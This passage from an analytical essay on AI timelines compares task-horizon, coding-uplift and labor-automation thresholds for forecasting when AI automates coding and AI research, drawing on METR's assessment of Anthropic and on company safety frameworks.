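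Lifland based the six-month estimate on a chain of guesses. Taking away intermediate scores might set AI back by one to 18 months, but would be only 5 to 50 percent of the way to work that is really hard to evaluate. An AI that could already do massive coding projects would have learned to cope with a good deal of poor feedback, and so would have covered 50 to 90 percent of the distance. Lifland expected skills from long, checkable tasks to carry over to vaguer ones because both contain many of the same smaller tasks. But Lifland admitted to having been repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improved on easily scored benchmarks and how little practical effect followed. Schwarz quoted this admission in support of FutureSearch's longer estimate.

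The other large differences follow a similar pattern. Lifland treated work in huge codebases as an extension of what AI could already do, and estimated it from how the number of changed lines grows with task length. FutureSearch thought a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of task that might require new training data. Lifland relied on estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling about fiftyfold a year, while FutureSearch expected about tenfold. Schwarz thought the most likely unforeseen difficulty was getting many agents to divide up a project and combine their results.

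Developments since then allow a first, weak comparison. Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 public models already had 50 percent horizons of a month or more on software tasks that are easy to check. This suggests that AI was near the start of the gaps, though perhaps not at 80 percent reliability. An automated coder doesn't need to match the superhuman coder's cost and speed, and without that step Lifland's medians add up to about 18 months and FutureSearch's to 48. Horizons now double about 1.7 times as fast as in 2024, so progress since March 2026 might equal 15 months at the 2024 pace, which is too little to favor either side. But if AI companies still need their engineers in late 2027, FutureSearch's estimates will look better than Lifland's.

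### From ten years to 125, and from three years to one

The December 2025 model dropped the separate estimates for each gap and went back to a single required horizon. It relates METR's trend to "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. It then extends the trend to the required horizon to find the effective compute needed for an automated coder. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises from today's level and reaches 100 percent at that level of effective compute. A longer required horizon therefore delays the automated coder and slows the partial automation before it.

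Lifland set the requirement at about 125 years and Kokotajlo set it at three years. Lifland's figure had risen more than twelvefold since April, even though the milestone had become easier. The change was modest relative to Lifland's own uncertainty, since 125 years was at about the 75th percentile of the earlier range.

In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one reader called both figures "complete overkill" for the point at which AI does enough of the coding that experiments and research taste become the main constraints on progress. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was far more than that point required, and said this was a large part of why he chose a lower number. Another commenter defended very long horizons as a way to allow for tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that self-contained tests don't require.

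The objection is a good one if the threshold is meant to date the start of much faster research. A company might reach that point while its AI still failed at a tenth of its coding tasks, because its engineers could do those. The objection carries less weight for the automated coder as defined, which has to do the work of the whole staff, including the last and most awkward tasks. Those may well be the ones that depend on years of experience with the company's systems.

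Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo had cut the requirement from three years to one because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", an Anthropic model with a measured 50 percent horizon of roughly 12 hours. They did not explain the reasoning, but Kokotajlo probably found the model more useful in practice than he had expected from an AI with that horizon. That would mean AI can automate coding at a shorter horizon than he had thought.

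Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo then assumed. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so most of the change had other causes. The group had also switched to METR's revised suite, added new models and shortened its estimate of the doubling time. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, with no reported change in the requirement.

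Nobody can observe an automated coder yet, so it is reasonable to learn about the threshold from experience with current models. But a strong model can then shorten the forecast twice, by raising the trend and by lowering the threshold. Opus 4.6 did both in the April update. The two effects are distinct if Kokotajlo judged the model by its usefulness on real projects, but they overlap if his impression came partly from the same kinds of tasks that METR measures. The report's one-phrase explanation isn't enough to tell which is the case.

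### Whether so wide a range constrains a forecast

In the 2026 AXRP interview, Lifland said the two biggest limitations of forecasting from task horizons are that people "disagree wildly" about how capable an automated coder has to be, and that it is hard to know how strongly the trend will accelerate. How much the required horizon matters depends on that acceleration.

Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 settings start from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If growth accelerates, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The table shows how long after April 2025 several requirements would be met under these settings, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

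| Required horizon at 80 percent | Doublings needed | Months, steady doubling | Months, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 9.4 | 42 | 28 |
| One work-year | 13.0 | 58 | 34 |
| Ten work-years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 125 work-years | 19.9 | 90 | 39 |
| 1,200 work-years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, it reaches the top of Lifland's range more than five years after the bottom. If the doublings speed up, the gap is 13 months, and requiring a horizon of 125 years instead of ten delays the date by less than three months. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that the exact requirement hardly matters once the curve is heading to infinity, Lifland broadly agreed, but said that it depends on how strong the acceleration is.

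An online critic who writes as titotal had attacked the same feature of the model from the other end. If the first doubling takes time *t* and each later one takes a fraction *d* of the time before, the total for infinitely many doublings is

$$t + td + td^2 + \cdots = \frac{t}{1-d}$$

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months (*t*) and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (*d*), the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so the date would be the same if AI's current horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) answers that how easy a doubling is should depend on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who assumes a much lower starting horizon should therefore also assume a longer first doubling, which shifts the whole curve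 later.

This is a fair answer about the starting point, but the requirement still matters little, because the required horizon is also missing from the formula. When growth accelerates this strongly, the date depends mainly on *t* and *d*, and there is little evidence for *d*. Titotal argued that the authors had put too much weight on acceleration. The authors replied that they should have put more on it, though they agreed that the recent speedup in METR's data was not strong evidence. They relied instead on the conceptual arguments that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one minute to two.

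Supporters of a one-month threshold argue similarly that an AI able to do a month's work has nearly all the skills it needs for a year's. Lifland uses this argument to support an accelerating trend rather than a low threshold. The two camps can therefore disagree widely about the required horizon and still expect automated coding at similar times. The weight Lifland gives to acceleration has also grown, from 45 percent in April 2025 to about 90 percent by the time of the podcast interview, so the 125-year figure affects Lifland's forecast less than its size suggests.

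The uncertainty is then about the rate of acceleration. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this rate could shift the forecast date for an automated coder by about two decades. It also suggests that task horizons are too poorly defined to settle the rate's value. Errors in the rest of the model can matter too. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that fixing one bug that titotal found delayed their median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. Together with other corrections and improvements, the fix moved Lifland's median in the simple extrapolation from August 2027 to November 2029. They also partly accepted titotal's criticism that even their wide ranges understated the uncertainty.

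A required horizon chosen for one forecasting model also may not suit another. Kokotajlo thinks a horizon most naturally means the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person than to use the AI. By that definition, steady doubling would never produce an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. Someone who expects steady doubling must therefore mean something else by a horizon, and Kokotajlo was unsure what requirement would then be right. Keeping the requirement at three years but switching to steady doubling delayed Kokotajlo's automated coder by five years, to 2034. Applying the later requirement of one year to METR's straight line therefore combines two views that Kokotajlo did not hold at the same time.

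The estimates are most informative about short horizons. In April 2025, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that a horizon of one work-month or less at 80 percent on METR's tests would be enough for a superhuman coder, and Kokotajlo's latest median for the easier milestone is 12 times as long. Both therefore expect companies to still need their engineers when AI first reaches a one-month horizon at 80 percent, which would be around the middle of 2028 at the current pace. The one-year and 125-year figures will be harder to check. AI Futures Project quoted Kokotajlo's worry that METR would have almost stopped measuring horizons by 2027, because the cost of building tasks and timing people on them rises as fast as the tasks get longer.

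## The case for measuring research speed instead of a horizon

Some forecasters doubt that any task horizon is the right mark. They would rather predict when AI will take over AI research by measuring how much it already speeds up the work and extending that trend. The AI Futures Project, whose members had required horizons of one to 125 work-years, mostly adopted this view in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to an automated coder. The dispute over how fast the horizon trend will accelerate gave them another reason to look for a different measure.

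### Extrapolating coding uplift

Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means engineers do two days' work in one. They track the gain, uplift minus one, and assume it grows exponentially. Going from an uplift of 1.25 to 1.5 counts as a doubling because the gain rises from 0.25 to 0.5, even though engineers become only a fifth faster.

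The simple version needs three numbers: today's uplift *U*₀, the uplift *U*₁ that an automated coder implies, and the doubling time *D* of the gain. The wait is then

$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

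Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, based on a METR trial that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. At the high end, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labor, and uplift on coding alone is presumably higher.

The doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Staff probably overstate their uplift, but this doesn't change the doubling time if they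 overstate the gain by the same factor each time.

The group's full model implies an uplift of 32 for an automated coder. Kokotajlo used 20 because the model leaves out the option of having AI complete coding tasks less efficiently than people would. The table shows how the answer changes with each input.

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the gain, months | Uplift of an automated coder | Months until automated coder |
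|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 44 |

Choosing a threshold of 20 rather than 32 changes the forecast by less than four months, whereas horizon requirements of one and 125 work-years are seven doublings apart. This is the method's main attraction. But much of the uncertainty has moved from the required value to the current one. METR can measure a current horizon to within a factor of two or three, while estimates of the current gain range from 0.04 to 3, a factor of 75, which changes the forecast by 31 months. The lowest figure comes from developers outside the AI companies, so the realistic range is narrower, though still wide.

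The group's other new method uses AI companies' revenue to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. Revenue is at least easy to observe. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd thought competition from open-source models made prices more likely to understate AI's value than to overstate it. However, revenue mostly reflects what customers will pay for, and a company could sell a lot of AI that does little for its own research.

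Lifland and colleagues found that uplift, revenue and horizons all gave similar dates for the automated coder, which they found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method only sets the level of effective compute at which the automated coder arrives, and the same model then turns that level into a date. The team's own forecasts still differed, with Kokotajlo's overall median at November 2027, Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030.

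### The limit set by the remaining human share

An uplift of 20 could mean that AI does all the coding at 20 times human speed, or that it does 95 percent of the coding almost instantly while people do the rest. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original horizon paper, based a model on the second case and published it through METR in February 2026. The model does not use horizons, and in it AI never automates all of AI research.

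Its first equation describes how fast software improves:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

Here *S* is the efficiency of AI algorithms, *L* is human labor, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the other tasks, so if AI does half of all the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as software gets better.

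The second equation gives the automated share:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log(CS) - \log E)\big)$$

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for horizons. *E* is the level of effective compute (*C* times *S*) at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how steeply automation rises as AI improves. Since σ approaches 1 without reaching it, some human work always remains.

The tasks that AI doesn't do limit the speed-up. Suppose a project consists of 100 equal tasks that take a team 100 days, and AI does 90 of them instantly. The team still needs ten days for the other ten, so the project goes ten times as fast. Speeding it up further requires AI to take over more tasks, not to become faster or cheaper. The speed-up in labor is 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of tasks that AI does.

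Research as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa's ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. The last column of the table uses those values, with computing power held fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Speed-up in labor | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 1.6 to 5 |
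| 99.9 percent | 1,000 | 1.9 to 11 |

On these numbers, a company could automate 90 percent of its research work and barely double its output. Going from 50 to 99 percent also takes between 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute, depending on *v*, and going from 99 to 99.9 percent multiplies that by about another 30 to 16,000.

Kwa's median date for 99 percent automation was nevertheless 2032. Computing power and the human workforce both keep growing in the model, and in most runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa called that "clearly transformative AI", although people would still be doing a small share of the research. If Kwa is right, automating the last human task is a poor threshold, because AI would transform research well before that happens.

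Kwa's model is deliberately conservative in assuming that automation never finishes and that people can't work around a hard task by doing more of the easy ones. Kwa built it in about 15 hours, with inputs that were mostly educated guesses. The guess for January 2026 was that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of research tasks, which corresponds to speeding up labor by a factor of 1.33 to 2. Kwa also doubted that anyone could test the model on past data, because there was so little automation before 2025.

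### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Nine months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly estimated how fast Anthropic's research was moving. METR staff worked with the company's internal data for about 11 weeks to produce it. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models.

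METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to the anonymous summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. It also saw internal forecasts and scores for unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves.

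METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that growth since October 2025 has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

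Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR then guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial jump in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at the company saw early signs of this ability.

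Readers can't check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and by METR's account it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Its reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge the 80 percent. METR did disclose the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

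Two critics have proposed other explanations. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), pointed out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that jump to coding agents, which were then too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later. METR's figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers, which fits this account fairly well. Over time it should become possible to tell the two explanations apart, because a single change in method would produce a steady new pace, while AI-driven research would produce a rising one.

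Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepted the speed-up but attributed less than half of it to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Tadepalli used a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labor accounts for only 55 percent of the combined effect, which reduces AI's share from METR's 80 percent to 44 percent. Even if AI also gets credit for the extra computing power because it made the purchase worthwhile, a feedback loop that needs more chips at every turn will be slower than one that runs on software alone.

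### What a doubled pace would imply

If AI really has come close to doubling the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of progress and compute growth hasn't changed, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widened this range to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

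Labor is only one input to better algorithms. If labor and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires the square of that boost to labor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimated that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast, as if each had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic staff had informally reported being about twelve times as fast.

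Others have given different figures for the boost needed to double progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed about fivefold and thought the AI Futures Project's model would imply about eightfold. Anthropic had earlier estimated that it would take about a 40-fold uplift, roughly ten times what its staff reported. How to interpret METR's estimate depends on which figure is right. If today's uplift is tenfold and applies to coding, then under the August formula the automated coder would be about five months away instead of 21.

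In their November 10 update, Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, close to the result of crediting AI with 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). That was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

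METR's estimate is also higher than Kwa's model would lead us to expect. With every relevant input at its most favorable value, the model projects a gain in research output from automation of roughly 1.8 by November 2026, and ordinary values give far less. Either automation moved faster than Kwa guessed, labor matters more to research than Kwa assumed, or METR's estimate is too high.

The AI Futures forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Their straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's own data on automated tasks gives late 2027. Self-reported labor uplift gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, gives February 2027, but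 the date moves later if the runs must also match an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May.

None of these methods needs a horizon. But they depend heavily on METR's assessment, which the group named as the largest single reason it changed its mind, so the methods' rough agreement does little to confirm that assessment. The group published quickly, warned of possible errors and had no firm explanation of why its model had been wrong.

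In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly toward the view that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI was already much better at research than Davidson had realized and was improving faster. Davidson updated only moderately toward a separate claim, that progress will keep accelerating after full automation until it produces superintelligence, and thought this could still go either way.

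For the second conclusion, Davidson divided the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI has to supply more research labor, more labor has to produce more total research effort, and more effort has to produce better AI. Davidson thought the evidence had become much stronger for the first step and slightly stronger for the third. For the second step, the doubling seemed to rule out the strictest view, that extra labor is useless without extra computing power, but a shortage of computing power could still limit progress a little later. Davidson assumed that only labor had accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic expanded its research compute at the same time, the doubling is much weaker evidence of what extra labor can achieve alone.

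Davidson expected full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop. In that case, a threshold based on automating research would mark a large speedup that might still fall well short of an industrial revolution.

### Fast research at short horizons

When METR made its assessment, the best public models had 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours. Greenblatt had expected research to speed up substantially at a one-month horizon, which is 2.6 doublings longer.

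Part of the gap may come from comparing different models. Anthropic's researchers use unreleased models, which may have longer horizons than the public ones. The measurements are also weak in this range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from the earlier task suite, warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

A speed-up at short horizons is plausible because researchers can break their own work into pieces of a few hours, hand those to AI and check the results. They supply the context and direction that an AI would need a long horizon to supply for itself. By Kwa's formula, labor goes twice as fast once AI can do half the tasks, regardless of how long those tasks are.

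Speeding up research and replacing researchers are therefore separate thresholds, possibly years apart. Someone worried about the first should not wait for a one-month horizon, let alone a one-year horizon. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR criticized the company's argument for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A long horizon may still be the better guide to the second threshold, because an AI working without people has to keep a project on course.

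Faster research also makes dates forecast by extending a steady trend less reliable. At the current pace, a horizon of one work-year at 80 percent reliability is 31 months away. If progress doubled in speed again soon, it would be about 15 months away. The current pace presumably already includes some of the recent acceleration. It is about 1.2 times as fast as METR's January estimate for the period since 2023. That ratio is closer to the 1.4 METR found across all developers than to the 1.9 it found for Anthropic.

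Forecasters who measure research speed still have to choose a threshold, as they do with horizons. Research that goes twice as fast is not yet transformative in Karnofsky's sense, and Kwa's "clearly transformative" world has hundreds of times today's research output. The threshold would fall somewhere between the two.

### How AI companies word their thresholds

AI companies have had to choose such a number for their safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger precautions once their models reach certain abilities. In October 2024, the main threshold for AI research in Anthropic's policy was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. An earlier checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours.

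Anthropic has since switched to a threshold based on the speed of progress. Under the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra summarizes it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

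The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its levels by both role and speed. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set one level at AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, without giving a number. They set another at AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost.

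These later thresholds all use a role or a speed rather than a task length, presumably because the companies found those easier to connect to the danger they want to guard against. A company can in principle test whether an AI can fill a role before using it, but a speed-up shows only after the company has used the AI for some time, which is probably why Anthropic added "or expect" to its wording. The speed thresholds also differ, so a company at METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up would reach Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

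Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to apply such a line. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low but still found a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

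In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra judged that it already had. The plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to show which is right. The answer also depends on the definition of doubling. METR's estimate puts the company at the threshold if total progress has to double, with AI as a plausible main cause, but the AI Futures figure of 1.7 is below the threshold if AI's own contribution has to double the pace.

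### The difficulty of measuring uplift

The most rigorous way to measure uplift is to randomly assign developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, but this is getting harder. METR reported in February 2026 that its latest trial was likely to give only a lower bound on uplift. Developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it, so the trial missed the cases where AI helps most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have added to the problem. Such trials will become less informative as models improve.

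METR also tried a cheaper method, estimating time savings from 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff. A language model judged how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI, and the estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Even a correct figure for time saved can mislead, because people start doing tasks that weren't worth doing before AI made them quick. In a survey published in May 2026, METR therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of the work. A 20-fold increase in speed could be a much smaller increase in value, so the two measures would reach the same threshold on different dates.

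Counts of output have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain. In July, METR estimated what an eightfold increase would mean for research. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, one standard economic formula gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8, and the other formulas METR tried also gave more than 2. The METR author was fairly confident in that lower bound, but it depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. If the extra code is padded and the real increase is only fourfold, the first formula gives 2, and if it is twofold, 1.4.

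The uplift method relies most on self-reports, which are the weakest of these sources. In the same May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and earlier research on how badly people judge their own speed-up. A constant bias would not change the doubling time, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. But enthusiasm for AI inside AI companies may well have grown as the models improved, and that growth would then account for part of the measured trend.

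METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, suggests a way around some of these problems. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and spent up to eight hours making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody had to work without AI, so refusals to take part should be less of a problem. Repeating the experiment with each new model would give a trend in uplift that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. But it would not give the starting level of uplift, and a single task with a clear score has the same limits as the tasks behind METR's horizons.

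Better access to AI companies would help more than better trials. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed that companies track 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers they employ and how they divide their computing power. Chan and colleagues thought no single measure was reliable enough by itself, and suggested that companies report the sensitive ones to governments in confidence. Anthropic began publishing three measures of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to host outside evaluators from several organizations. During METR's assessment, though, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety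 and capabilities work.

Task horizons have the practical advantage that outsiders can measure them. METR can test any public model on its own tasks and publish the results, but only an AI company can show how fast its research is going, and it has commercial reasons to exaggerate or conceal that speed.

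## The case for setting the mark at broad labor automation

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, and software engineers and AI researchers do only a small part of the world's work. An AI company could automate its whole research staff while hospitals, building sites and most offices carried on much as before. On this view, the threshold should be AI that can do most of the work people do for a living, rather than AI that can do coding or research, and horizons on software tasks are poor evidence of how close such AI is.

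### Why people still do ten-minute tasks

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025), a researcher at Epoch AI, noted that the best AIs of the time had 50 percent horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks. If the same figure held for work in general, AI should already have been able to take over most tasks that take a person ten minutes. Yet billions of people still wrote their own emails, few of which take an hour. Ho gave three main reasons for this gap.

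METR's tasks nearly all come from software, and horizons differ enormously between kinds of work. By a rough calculation that Ho cites, AIs tested on chess in the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. By some measures, people can do about 35 percent of the US economy's tasks remotely, and software makes up a smaller share.

Ho also thought that AI lacked context. It could write a plausible email faster than any person, but a good reply to a job inquiry or a follow-up to a conversation depends on what people said earlier and what the sender wants. Giving AI that information might mean routinely recording in-person conversations, which would raise privacy and security problems and require a change in social norms. Finally, much real work needs success rates of 95 percent or more. Extending METR's curve to 99 percent cuts a one-hour horizon to less than a minute, although the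 data are too thin for that figure to be reliable.

The argument treats a lack of automation as evidence that AI lacks ability, so it's weaker if people are just slow to use AI. Ho cites a survey in which 27 percent of respondents had never intentionally used AI at work. Of those, 58 percent said AI tools were "not helpful, required or used" in their work, while only 14 percent said they didn't understand how to use them. But respondents could have chosen the most popular answer because their employers were slow to adopt AI or because the tools weren't good enough.

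Later results suggest that subject matter isn't the main obstacle. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark includes tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) found that AI's economic effects were still muted. Benchmark designers need clean, self-contained tasks that they can run often, so a model can do well on GDPval without the context it would need in an office. Either that missing context or slow adoption could explain the muted effects.

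Ho's argument is also an objection to the claim that AI can complete long projects by splitting them up. AI that could do every one-second task still couldn't automate the whole economy, because such small pieces depend too much on one another. The objection is weaker against a one-month threshold, because month-long pieces contain more of their own context. It applies most to jobs in which each task depends on many other people.

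### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, was the first systematic comparison. METR estimated how long the tasks in nine existing benchmarks take people, then found the horizons that best fit published AI scores. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does on its own tasks. It used a different method for driving.

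Horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

These estimates are rough, especially for computer use. OSWorld's creators traced 75 percent of failures on their test, the main computer-use benchmark, to inaccurate mouse clicks, so part of the gap may reflect clumsy tools. METR had almost no evidence on the skills behind management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also expected real work to be harder than benchmark tasks in every domain.

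The threshold depends mostly on whether AI's progress on other kinds of work lags its progress on software by a constant factor or is slower. In the comments on Ho's post, one reader expected slower progress on benchmarks that track economic value more closely. Kwa, who worked on METR's comparison, predicted that such tasks would be harder by a constant factor but that AI would improve on them at similar rates. If Kwa is right, we can estimate the date of broad automation by adding a fixed delay to the date AI reaches a given software horizon. For a factor of 50, the delay is 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the current pace. If the reader is right, the delay keeps growing. METR's data fit Kwa's prediction for computer use and the reader's for driving.

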